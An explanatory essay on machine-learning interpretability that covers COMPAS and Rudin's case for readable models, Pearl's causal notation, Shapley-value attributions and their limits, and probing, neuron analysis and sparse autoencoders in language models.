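Dressel and Farid (2018), in *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism*, showed that a linear model using only age and number of previous convictions predicted recidivism nearly as well as COMPAS, as did people with no legal expertise who answered an online survey. In *The Limits of Human Predictions of Recidivism*, Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment on the same data and got similar results, with accuracies of 64% for their participants, 65% for COMPAS and 68% for their own simple regression. However, statistical models beat people on three other datasets, so the result is a poor reason to go back to unaided judgment.

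An accuracy of 65% is also a low standard to match. In ProPublica's data, predicting that no defendant would reoffend would have been right 55% of the time. When the available information predicts the future so poorly, an elaborate model has little room to be more accurate than a simple one.

One rival to COMPAS is a list of three rules that Rudin presents in full. It predicts an arrest within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, or has more than three previous offences. Otherwise it predicts no arrest. Its error rates in Broward County are about the same as COMPAS's.

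A program called CORELS found these rules by searching for the list $f$ that minimises

$$\frac{\text{number of training cases } f \text{ gets wrong}}{n} + \lambda \times (\text{number of rules in } f)$$

where $n$ is the number of training cases and $\lambda$ is the price of each extra rule. If $\lambda$ is 0.01, a further rule must reduce the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place. There are far too many possible lists to try them all, but CORELS can prove that whole families of them cannot win and skip them. On the Broward data it finds the best list in under a minute.

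### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin argued that organisations should use readable models for important decisions instead of explaining unreadable ones afterwards. Rudin's reasons were that such explanations must sometimes be wrong and that, for many of these decisions, a readable model would be just as accurate.

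Rudin supports the first premise by arguing that an explanation that reproduced the black box exactly would make it unnecessary, because people could use the readable explanation as the model instead. If the black box is still needed, the explanation must therefore differ from it somewhere. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which.

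An explanation can also match a model's outputs but misstate how the model produces them. Suppose a model uses age and criminal record, both correlated with race. A second model that uses race might imitate it well, but would then wrongly attribute a prediction to the defendant's race, which the first model never received. Rudin thinks ProPublica made roughly this mistake in its regression.

This argument works against explanations that stand in for the whole model, but it is weaker against more modest ones. "Two fewer convictions would have given this defendant a low score" can be exactly true of a model nobody understands, and anyone able to run the model can check it. The statement leaves out nearly everything else about the model, but that doesn't make it wrong. Some explanations also only need to be good enough to suggest a test. The heatmaps that drew attention to the copyright tag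 on the horse photographs were incomplete, but erasing the tag confirmed that the model relied on it. Rudin's objection still holds for a defendant who gets one explanation and no chance to run tests.

The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Rudin limits it to structured data, that is, tables whose columns are already meaningful, such as age or income. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, different algorithms performed within 1% of each other. Bigger gains came from reading the results to find and correct mistakes in the data. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest to build a black box for predicting loan defaults and then explain it. Rudin and others instead built a readable model, which did as well as the black boxes, and they won a prize.

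Rudin also gives a reason to expect this. Limited data usually cannot identify one best model, so a large set of models, which Rudin calls the Rashomon set, will predict about equally well. A larger set is more likely to include a readable model. Rudin therefore treats this abundance as an advantage, though Breiman had complained about it because equally good equations can imply that different variables matter. Breiman's complaint still applies to whichever readable model an organisation picks. The model's rules show how the organisation decides, but another, equally accurate list of rules might have decided some people's cases differently.

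None of this guarantees that a readable model exists for a given problem, and the evidence on tabular data is mixed. Breiman's random forest made noticeably fewer mistakes on the hepatitis patients than logistic regression did. Rudin would reply that logistic regression is only one readable method, and that analysts often give up before trying the better ones. The additive model for pneumonia supports that reply, since it beat logistic regression and doctors could still inspect its curves. But building such models takes more skill and time, and Rudin concedes that many organisations don't have the staff.

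Images are harder, because a single pixel means nothing by itself, so a short rule about pixels would be useless. Rudin uses a network that classifies images by comparing them with parts of its training photographs. During training, it selects parts that help identify a class, such as the head or throat of a particular species of sparrow. For a new photograph, it measures how closely parts of the image resemble these prototypes and adds up the weighted similarities. The user can see which parts of the image it compared with which prototypes, and Rudin reports that it is about as accurate as ordinary networks.

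These comparisons improve on a heatmap because they are part of the calculation. But an ordinary deep network still computes the similarities, so a user can see that it matched one throat to another without knowing whether the match was due to the plumage or the lighting. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) calls this approach a moderate form of interpretability by design. In the strong form, the whole model is simple. Grote defends the moderate form for clinical medicine and thinks the strong form may not be feasible there.

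Rudin says that no application in healthcare, criminal justice, energy or finance has yet turned out to need a fully black-box model, provided that interpretability is defined broadly and in a way that fits the field. That broad definition covers both the three rules for Broward County, which let a defendant check the whole decision by hand, and the bird network, which doesn't. A broader definition makes it easier to find an "interpretable" model, but people affected by its decisions learn less from the label. Rudin's worked examples are also limited to tables and images, and include no readable replacement for a model that answers questions in ordinary language.

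Rudin proposes that regulators ban black boxes from some high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A milder rule would only require sellers of a black box to report how well readable methods perform on the same task. The milder rule seems better to try first because it would test the second premise case by case.

### When tested accuracy may matter more

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that medicine should not insist on readable models. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and they still don't fully know why lithium stabilises mood. Evidence that these treatments work justifies their use. Theories about why a treatment should work have sometimes led to harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing more tissue would prevent breast cancer from returning, but trials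 eventually showed that they were wrong.

London adds that readable models can mislead their users. A doctor who sees that a model links a test result to lower risk may act on the link as if it were causal, even though the model has only learned a correlation. Accuracy also saves lives. If a black box detects a disease in 90% of the patients who have it and a readable model detects it in 85%, choosing the readable one means missing 50 more of every thousand such patients. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless something else makes up for the lost accuracy.

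If Rudin's second premise holds for a task, London's argument has nothing to bite on, because there is no accuracy to lose. They disagree about the remaining cases, and there Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, reply to London directly. A diagnosis helps nobody until a doctor acts on it. Suppose doctors follow 80% of the black box's correct warnings but 95% of the readable model's, because they can see what prompted them. The black box then leads to treatment for 720 of every thousand sick patients and the readable model for about 808. (These figures are invented, and they ignore false alarms.)

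Hatherley and colleagues go further and say that designers should take doctors' preference for readable systems into account even if it is only a prejudice, since a system that doctors refuse to use does no good. This seems right for a hospital buying software next month, but it is less convincing as a lasting principle, because prejudices can change. The cardiologist Eric Topol, in Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, suggests overwhelming proof as one way to change doctors' minds. Patients may not share the prejudice, since Hatherley and colleagues cite a citizens' jury whose members cared less about interpretability in healthcare than elsewhere.

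The reply depends on the assumption that doctors who can see a model's reasons will accept more of its correct advice without also accepting more of its mistakes. Plausible reasons might just as easily make a bad recommendation persuasive. To test the assumption, a trial could give some doctors the readable system and others the black box, then compare their patients' outcomes. Comparing only the two models' accuracy would not show how doctors respond to their advice.

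Grote attacks the comparison with drugs. A drug trial gives some evidence of how the drug will affect other patients, but a model's accuracy can drop when a hospital labels its records differently or buys a new scanner, as it did for the X-ray networks. Grote accepts, though, that readability is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to generalise well. London's answer is to approve each model only for specific tasks, test it on varied data and against ordinary care, and keep checking it afterwards. The comparison with drugs such as aspirin and lithium therefore sets a higher standard than it may first seem, and it does not justify relying on a model that has only scored well on old records.

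### Interpretability as a means

Maya Krishnan argued in 2020 that interpretability is often a poor way to achieve the goals people cite for it. Grote places Krishnan among the philosophers who treat opacity as a problem only when it gets in the way of a particular purpose. On this view, someone who wants a fair model should look for the most direct way to check that it is fair, which may be to compare outcomes, as in the study of the health-spending algorithm.

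Shen (2022) takes a similar idea much further in *Trust in AI*, arguing that being able to run a model at will, on any input, is both necessary and sufficient for deciding whether to trust it, and that seeing inside it is neither. For example, heart patients check their pulse after receiving a pacemaker and gradually stop checking, without ever learning how the device works.

If outsiders had been able to run COMPAS on invented defendants, they could have changed only the age and found out in minutes how the score depends on it. Northpointe's secrecy prevented people from both reading the model and testing it. A court could require the company to allow such tests without making it publish the model's weights, though the defendant would still not have the formula.

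Such access is sufficient only for somebody who knows what to test, so Shen's claim that it is always sufficient is too strong. Shen concedes that interpretability can reduce the amount of data needed, and that it helps when people have not fully specified what they want from a model. The pneumonia doctors were in that position, since nobody had thought to specify that asthmatics should not count as low-risk. Courts also have reason to see the rule itself, because a defendant may be entitled to dispute it even if it is accurate on average.

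### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The company behind COMPAS published another defence of the score in 2024, years after ProPublica's investigation. CUNY's *COMPAS and the Fairness Wars* gives students that defence alongside ProPublica's work and asks them to treat the choice between fairness measures as political and moral. For tabular data, Rudin's case for interpretable models remains the stronger one wherever someone has built such a model and found it as accurate as an opaque one. Turning her position into law would be harder, because a rule favouring interpretable models needs a test of what counts as interpretable, and researchers still had no agreed test in 2026.

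Rudin's argument applies poorly to general-purpose language models. A hospital can replace a risk score with a short list of rules, but no list of rules will summarise a patient's notes or answer a doctor's question about them. For these uses, the only practical alternative to an opaque model is often no model, and the case for using one has to rest on the kind of testing London asks for. Much of the available testing doesn't meet that standard, including the medical benchmarks on which leading models often didn't need the image to answer correctly.

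## Three things called a cause when a model is explained

London's warning that a doctor may mistake a learned correlation for a cause applies to explanations as well as to readable models. The explanation "Asthma lowered this patient's score" can be accurate and still give a doctor a false belief about asthma.

When people explain a model, they use the word "cause" for three different relations. The first is between things in the world, such as asthma making pneumonia more dangerous. The second is between the model's inputs and its score, as when changing the asthma entry on the form changes the score. The third is between activations inside a network and the score, which also changes when some of those activations are changed. People often present evidence for one of these relations as if it established another.

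### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that helps to keep them apart. A structural causal model is a list of variables with one equation for each:

$$X = f_X(\mathrm{pa}_X,\,U_X)$$

Here $\mathrm{pa}_X$ stands for the direct causes of $X$, called its parents, and $U_X$ for random noise. The right-hand side of the equation determines the left, but not the reverse. Drawing an arrow from each parent to its effect turns the list of equations into a graph, which must contain no loops. In the wet-ground example, today's weather $Z$ has an arrow to the wetness of the ground $X$ and another to tomorrow's weather $Y$.

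Pearl's do-operator represents an intervention. To work out the effect of $do(X=x)$, an analyst deletes the equation for $X$, puts the constant $x$ in its place and leaves every other equation alone. On the graph, this removes the arrows into $X$. A hose does the same thing to a lawn, because the wetness of the grass then no longer depends on the weather. When $Z$ is the only confounder, the two probabilities are

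$$P(Y\mid X=x)=\sum_z P(Y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid x)$$

$$P(Y\mid do(X=x))=\sum_z P(Y\mid x,z)\,P(z)$$

They differ only in the last term. Suppose that it rains on a third of all days, and that rain follows 60% of rainy days and 20% of dry ones. The ground is wet on 80% of rainy days and, because of sprinklers, on 10% of dry days. Someone who sees wet ground can be 80% sure that it rained today, so the chance of rain tomorrow is $0.8\times0.6+0.2\times0.2$, or 52%. Someone who wets the ground with a hose learns nothing about today's weather, so the chance stays at $\tfrac13\times0.6+\tfrac23\times0.2$, or 33%.

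A correlational model estimates the first probability. Pearl (2018) argues in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that passively collected data alone cannot give the second, however much of it there is. Estimating the second takes an experiment or assumptions about which arrows exist. Some of these assumptions can be tested against the data. If wet ground has no effect on tomorrow's weather, it should predict nothing further once today's weather is known. But if the graph also had an arrow from $X$ to $Y$, every pair of variables would be connected and the data could not test the graph at all, so the answer would be only as good as the analyst's assumptions. Pearl ranks a third kind of question above both, the counterfactual, which is about what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different.

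### The asthma entry and the disease

A trained model is also a causal system, and an easy one to experiment on. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) distinguish the true features of a person or object from the numbers entered into the model. The two normally match, but an experimenter can change the numbers without changing the person or object. Because only these inputs determine the output, the experimenter doesn't need to know how the features affect one another in the world.

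Take the invented triage example again, in which only the asthmatics got intensive care, and assume that the two groups are otherwise alike. For a model $f$ trained on the hospital's records,

$$f(\text{asthma}) = 0.05 \;<\; f(\text{no asthma}) = 0.10$$

$$P(\text{death}\mid do(\text{asthma, home})) = 0.20 \;>\; P(\text{death}\mid do(\text{no asthma, home})) = 0.12$$

Entering "asthma" on the form lowers the model's score, while having asthma makes a patient who is sent home more likely to die. A claim about how asthma affects the risk of death is incomplete unless it specifies the care patients receive. If asthmatics continue to get intensive care because of their asthma, having asthma lowers their death rate through that treatment.

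An experiment on a model shows what the model does with an input, but the model may have learned to do that from any correlation in its training data. A causal explanation of the model's behavior therefore doesn't imply that the model has learned causal relationships in the world.

The distinction between correlation and cause also applies to a network's inner parts. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a language model that refuses some requests. Finding that its activations at some layer predict refusal establishes a correlation. If researchers then overwrite those activations and refusals become more or less common, they have evidence of a cause inside the network. But tracing the asthma entry through every layer of a pneumonia network would not show how asthma affects the lungs.

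Researchers often don't distinguish clearly between these levels of evidence in their papers. Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims about models' internals in 50 papers and found that readers could take roughly half of them to mean more than the evidence supported. They attribute this more to the field's unsettled vocabulary than to its experiments.

### Shapley values

Many explanations are attributions, which score how much each input contributed to one output. A popular way to calculate them comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built on earlier uses of the rule to create a method called SHAP, in which the inputs are the players and the model's output is the winnings.

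Let $v(S)$ be the output to expect when only the inputs in the set $S$ are known. With $n$ inputs in a full set $N$, the Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fractions are the weights in an average. When the inputs are revealed one at a time, the expected output moves by some amount as input $i$ appears, and the value for $i$ is the average of that amount over all possible orders. The values add up to the difference between this output and the model's average output. Lundberg and Lee showed that no other additive scheme has this property along with two more: missing inputs get no credit, and an input's score never falls if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination.

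This uniqueness holds only after someone has chosen $v$. Most models can't run with an input missing, so the analyst must fill the gap with something. Conditioning fills it with values that tend to occur alongside the known ones. Intervention fixes the known inputs and draws the rest from the data without regard to them. Writing $\bar S$ for the inputs outside $S$,

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]\qquad v_{\text{int}}(S)=\mathbb{E}[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})]$$

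An example from Janzing and colleagues shows how much this matters. The model is $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$, so it ignores $x_2$. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two always match in the data. The case to explain is $(1,1)$, where the output is 1. The average output is 0.5, which leaves a difference of 0.5 to divide between the two inputs.

| Inputs known | $v$ by conditioning | $v$ by intervention |
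|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $x_1$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ only | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Only the row for $x_2$ differs. Conditioning on $x_2=1$ implies that $x_1=1$, so the expected output is 1. Setting $x_2=1$ by intervention leaves $x_1$ equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the expected output stays at 0.5.

There are two orders in which to reveal the inputs. If $x_1$ comes first, it moves the expected output from 0.5 to 1 and $x_2$ then adds nothing, whichever method fills the gaps. If $x_2$ comes first, conditioning gives it the whole 0.5 and leaves nothing for $x_1$, whereas intervention gives $x_2$ nothing and $x_1$ the 0.5. The averages are

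$$\text{conditioning: }\ \phi_1=\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0)=0.25,\quad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.25$$

$$\text{intervention: }\ \phi_1=\tfrac12(0.5)+\tfrac12(0.5)=0.5,\quad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(0)=0$$

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues concluded that conditioning is a mistake, because it gives credit to an input the model never uses. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by conditioning, but because that is hard to compute, they approximated it by treating the inputs as independent, which amounts to intervention. Janzing and colleagues therefore thought the software was right despite its mistaken theory, and that people who tried to bring it closer to the theory were making it worse.

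They supported this with experiments on linear models, in which intervention came closer to the correct attributions. But they defined an input's correct attribution as its weight multiplied by its distance from its average, which is exactly what intervention gives for a linear model. The experiments therefore show that the difference is large in practice, but can't show which definition is right.

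Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argued that the choice depends on the purpose. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lending site LendingClub, ranked each applicant's inputs by their Shapley values, and replaced as many as ten of them, one after another, with the average value. The predicted risk of default fell much further when they followed the ranking from intervention. For an applicant who wants to know why the model refused a loan, an attribution should be true to the model. However, the predicted risk can fall without the real risk falling, as Lipton's example of borrowers with higher credit limits shows.

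The other case was a search for genes that affect how leukaemia responds to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated the response by adding up 40 of them, plus some noise. They then fitted a lasso, a kind of regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. Conditioning spread credit to the dropped genes, and its ranking recovered more of the 40 than intervention's did. A biologist choosing genes for further tests would want this, since they have no interest in the particular regression. But intervention did about as well as this when applied to a regression that shares weight among correlated genes. That regression took seconds to fit, while the calculations for conditioning took six hours.

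"True to the data" is an unfortunate phrase if it suggests "true to the causes". The simulated response had all its causes among the measured genes, and no gene was an effect of the response. Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, show what can happen otherwise. A patient eats breakfast before a blood test for diabetes, and the glucose reading is

$$G = 85 + 0.4\,C + 40\,Y + \text{noise}$$

where $C$ is the carbohydrate eaten, in grams, and $Y$ is 1 for a diabetic and 0 otherwise. A reading of 125 suggests diabetes in someone who ate nothing. After 100 grams of carbohydrate it is what a healthy person would have. Among patients with the same reading, then, a bigger breakfast makes diabetes less likely, and conditioning gives carbohydrates a negative attribution. A careless reader might conclude that a large breakfast protects against diabetes.

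Martin and Haufe correct this with a causal graph of the world, and breakfast then gets an attribution of zero. This correctly reflects that breakfast is not associated with diabetes, but it would misdescribe a good diagnostic model, which has to use breakfast to interpret the reading. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) also uses a graph, to credit an input for its effects on other inputs as well as on the output. Both approaches require someone to know which variables cause which.

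Intervention also has a problem, because it can run the model on inputs that never occur. In the small example, it uses $(0,1)$ to find the expected output when only $x_2$ is known. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, object that the model was not trained on such inputs, so its outputs there may be unreliable. They built artificial data in which outliers differed from normal cases in five known features out of 20, and trained a detector that made no mistakes. Explanations by intervention failed to rank those five features highest for a quarter of outliers when there was little noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level, while explanations by conditioning did far better.

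Breiman's method of scrambling one variable at a time has the same weakness. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacements that reduce or avoid the impossible cases.

Frye and colleagues also object that intervention can hide discrimination. They trained a network on census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions for 98.5% of people, but intervention now gave sex an attribution of zero. Conditioning gave much the same attributions for both networks. An auditor who saw only the zero attribution might wrongly conclude that the predictions no longer differed between men and women.

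The disagreement is easier to judge with a second tiny model, $g(x_1,x_2)=x_2$. It matches $f$ on every case in the data, and conditioning explains the two identically. Intervention gives all the credit to $x_1$ in $f$ and to $x_2$ in $g$. This difference matters in practice only if the inputs might stop matching, as a hospital's metal marker and its rate of pneumonia do at another hospital, because the input a model uses then determines whether it fails. Someone looking for shortcuts therefore has good reason to use intervention, preferably with altered inputs that could plausibly occur. Conditioning is more useful for checking outcomes for discrimination, though comparing the outcomes directly is simpler.

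### What attributions cannot guarantee

An attribution can still be an unreliable guide to what happens when an input changes, even if the gaps are filled in the right way. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) consider a user who has an attribution for one case and wants to know how the output would respond to a modest change in one input. They prove a limit on attributions that have two properties, completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the output minus its average. Linearity means that if a model adds up separate functions of each input, each input gets the score it would have got alone. SHAP in its usual form has both properties, as does integrated gradients, which adds up the output's sensitivity along a path from a reference input.

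The user must decide between two behaviours, such as "the output rises" and "the output falls". Call the guaranteed rate of correct answers specificity for models of the first kind and sensitivity for models of the second. Any rule based only on the attribution satisfies

$$\text{specificity} \le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

This kind of attribution is no better than a coin toss for judging whether the output would rise or fall if an applicant's input changed slightly. When income is the only input, the attribution is the model's output for the applicant minus its average output. If both are 0.6, the attribution is zero, whether the output rises, falls or stays flat as income increases near the applicant's own. Someone could leave the model unchanged near this applicant and change it elsewhere so that the average, and therefore the attribution, took any value.

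The proof requires that the model be able to bend in this way, so it assumes that the input is continuous, that some of the reference data lie outside the neighbourhood, and that the possible models include functions made of joined straight pieces, as ordinary neural networks can be. It does not apply if the user knows the model is linear, nor to the two-valued example above. The theorem also does not cover conditioning when inputs are correlated, since conditioning gave $x_2$ a score of 0.25 where $x_2$ alone would have got nothing, but this is not a reason to prefer conditioning.

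The guarantee also concerns the worst model in the class, and the methods might work better on real networks. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. They used the methods to predict whether raising or lowering an input would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that measure sensitivity only near the case in question sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

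Their alternative is to run the model many times on altered inputs. If the model has ten inputs and its output never changes faster than they do, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the inputs moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. This supports Shen's case for access to a model, at least for users who know what they want to ask.

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) reach a related result by asking whether an explanation of one case rules out anything about the model's predictions for other cases. SHAP explanations do so for decision trees with only a few levels of questions, but not for trees of unlimited size. This gives Rudin some support, since the explanations are most informative when the model is already fairly simple.

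### Which cause each aim needs

Someone contesting a decision needs to know which inputs caused the output. If a loan was refused, rerunning the model with one entry changed shows exactly how that change affects the output for that applicant. Advice on what to do next also requires knowledge of causes in the world, because paying off a debt may empty a savings account whose balance is another input to the model. An argument that the model's rule is mistaken, such as an asthmatic's objection to being sent home, requires this knowledge too.

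Developers repairing a model also start with the inputs. Erasing the copyright tag was enough to show that the horse classifier depended on it. Developers need to know about the world and the model's intended use to decide whether a dependence is a fault, since the asthma pattern is sound for an insurer but dangerous for a hospital. Inner causes matter when they want to correct a network by editing it, because they have to find a part they can change to remove the fault without damaging much else.

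Only causes in the world answer scientists' questions. An attribution can suggest which of a thousand genes to test first, but the evidence that a gene affects the response has to come from an experiment or from a causal graph that scientists can defend without relying on the attribution.

Safety work most needs knowledge of the causes inside a network, because developers want to know what the network will do in situations they haven't tested. Joshi and colleagues add that safety checks often involve counterfactual questions, such as whether an output would have been harmful if nobody had intervened, and that an average effect over many prompts does not answer them. Counterfactuals are easier to test in networks than in patients, because researchers can run the same prompt again with a single activation changed. It is harder to show that the change would have the same effect on untested prompts.

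## What a network represents: reading its inner states

Before researchers can change an activation to see what it does, they have to choose one. A large language model computes millions of activations for every word it processes, and none of them is labeled. Researchers usually start by looking for activations that rise and fall with some property of the input. This method finds correlations, which can mislead in the same ways as correlations between inputs and outcomes.

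### Probes

A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. Suppose researchers want to know whether a language model keeps track of whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural. They collect a few thousand sentences and label each one. They then run every sentence through the network, leaving its weights alone, and save the activations at one layer as a list of numbers $h$. On most of these labelled lists they train a linear classifier:

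$$P(\text{plural}\mid h)=\sigma(w^\top h+b)$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each activation, $b$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. Finally, researchers measure the probe's accuracy on sentences they kept out of its training. If half the sentences are plural, guessing gives 50%, so a score of 95% shows that the activations at that layer carry the information.

Researchers usually keep probes linear because a powerful classifier could work out the answer itself, since the raw text already contains everything needed to tell singular from plural. If a weighted sum of activations is enough to tell them apart, the network has already done most of the computation. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations, with plural sentences further along it than singular ones. Researchers call a property that a network represents in its activations a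 feature, and they often look for features as such directions.

A probe is itself a correlational model, so it can learn shortcuts. If most of the plural sentences are about animals, the probe may detect animals instead of plurals, and testing it on held-out sentences from the same collection will not reveal the mistake.

Even a probe that detects the right property may have found something the network never uses. Take an invented network whose input $x$ is 0 or 1. It copies the input into two units, but the second unit has an outgoing weight of zero:

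$$h_1=x,\qquad h_2=x,\qquad y=3h_1+0\cdot h_2$$

A probe on the second unit that predicts "1" whenever $h_2>0.5$ is always right. But when $x=1$, the network's output is 3, and it stays at 3 even if $h_2$ is set to 0 or 500. Setting $h_1$ to 0 changes the output to 0. Probes on the two units are equally accurate, even though the output depends only on $h_1$.

Real networks rarely have weights of exactly zero, but their layers pass on a great deal of information about the input whether or not later layers need it. The X-ray study also left it unclear whether the pneumonia network used what the images revealed about the hospital.

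### Controls for probes

In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check on whether a probe reads a property from the activations or memorises its training examples. Their main case was part of speech, with 45 possible labels. For the check, which they called a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. "Dog" might always get label 17. The random labels have nothing to do with language, so a probe can predict them only by memorising which word has which label. They then defined

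$$\text{selectivity}=\text{accuracy on the real task}-\text{accuracy on the control task}$$

They tried this on ELMo, a language model of the time. With activations from its first layer, a linear probe and a probe with one hidden layer both labelled about 97% of words with the right part of speech. On the random labels, the linear probe scored about 71%, for a selectivity of 26 points, and the probe with a hidden layer scored about 93%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The second probe's 97% is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since that probe did nearly as well with meaningless labels. Linear probes were slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer than on its first but more selective, so which layer looked better depended on the measure.

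Selectivity can reveal that a probe is too powerful, but it does not help with the two-unit network. There, a probe with a single weight can memorise almost nothing, yet it still reads the input perfectly from the useless unit.

Another control is to run the same analysis on an untrained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 neuroscience demonstration in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found regions of its brain that predicted the emotional scenes, because it tested so many locations without correcting for chance. Researchers who search thousands of neurons for dozens of properties run the same risk. Méloux and colleagues cite reports that probes, attributions and even causal analyses can give plausible explanations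 of networks with random weights. If a probe does nearly as well on an untrained copy as on the trained network, its accuracy mostly reflects the input and the probe.

Amnesic probing, which Yanai Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, goes further and tests whether the network uses the property. They train a linear probe and then subtract the part of each list of activations that lies along the probe's direction:

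$$h'=h-\frac{w^\top h}{w^\top w}\,w$$

The probe now gives the same answer for every input. Other directions may carry the same information, so the researchers train a new probe on $h'$, subtract again, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. Then they run the rest of the network on the altered activations and check whether the network's output has become worse.

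They tried this on the last layer of BERT, a language model from Google. Given a sentence with every word visible, BERT reproduced 94% of the words correctly. When they removed information about which of 12 broad parts of speech each word belonged to, it reproduced 62%. Removing the same number of random directions left it at 90%, so most of the damage came from the information they had chosen to remove. A probe could also identify the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, but BERT still reproduced 94% of the words after they removed this information. At that layer and for that task, phrase beginnings were much like the second unit in the invented network.

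Amnesic probing is imprecise. Removing part-of-speech information meant removing more than 200 of the layer's 768 directions, which will also have removed any other property correlated with part of speech. Activation patching, a more targeted intervention, copies chosen activations from one run of a network into another.

### Reading one neuron at a time

A probe can find only a property that somebody thought to label. To find other properties, researchers can start with individual neurons. A neuron is a single unit of a layer, and its activation is one number. Researchers run a large collection of text through the network, pick out the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for what those passages have in common.

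In 2021 Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that inferring a neuron's meaning from the text that activates it most can give a false result. They collected the sentences that most activated particular neurons in BERT, using several collections of text. A neuron would appear to represent one clear, simple concept in one collection and a different one in another. The same happened with directions that combined many neurons. Each collection covers only a narrow part of English, so its strongest examples may share a theme that comes more from the collection than from the neuron. Researchers can guard against this error by testing a proposed meaning on other data, including weaker activations and passages that should not activate the neuron.

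Individual neurons often respond to several seemingly unrelated kinds of input. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The best-known example, in the image classifier InceptionV1, responded to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Another, in a small language model, responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that involves several neurons. Three features can share two neurons if their directions are 120 degrees apart:

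$$d_1=(1,\,0),\qquad d_2=\left(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right),\qquad d_3=\left(-\tfrac12,\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

To read a feature, a later layer multiplies the activations by that feature's direction, adds up the results and replaces a negative total with zero. If only the first feature is present, the totals are 1, −½ and −½, which become 1, 0 and 0, so the reading is exact. If the first two features occur together, each reads as ½ instead of 1. The arrangement therefore works well when features rarely occur together, which is true of most things a text might mention. But the second neuron now rises for one feature and falls for another, so it has no single meaning when examined alone.

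### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, researchers need to find the directions, and there may be far more of them than neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to do this. It takes a list of activations $h$ from the network under study and rewrites it as a sum of items from a dictionary of $m$ directions, with $m$ usually much larger than the number of activations:

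$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(Wh+c),\qquad \hat h=b+\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_i\,d_i$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so each $z_i$ says how much of item $i$ is present. Training adjusts the directions $d_i$, the weights $W$ and the constants $b$ and $c$ to minimise

$$\underbrace{\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2}_{\text{reconstruction error}}+\underbrace{\lambda\sum_{i=1}^{m}z_i}_{\text{sparsity penalty}}$$

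Each direction has a fixed length of one, because training could otherwise shrink every $z_i$ and lengthen the directions to avoid the penalty. A larger $\lambda$ leaves fewer items active at once but makes the reconstruction less accurate. No term in this formula measures whether an item means anything to people or whether the original network uses it. Researchers hope that a short description of the activations will also describe them in terms of features.

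In 2023 a team at Anthropic tried the method on a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. The team scored neurons and dictionary items on a 14-point scale for how well a single concept explained their activations. The median dictionary item scored 12, while the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. Some dictionary items responded to Arabic script and others to DNA sequences.

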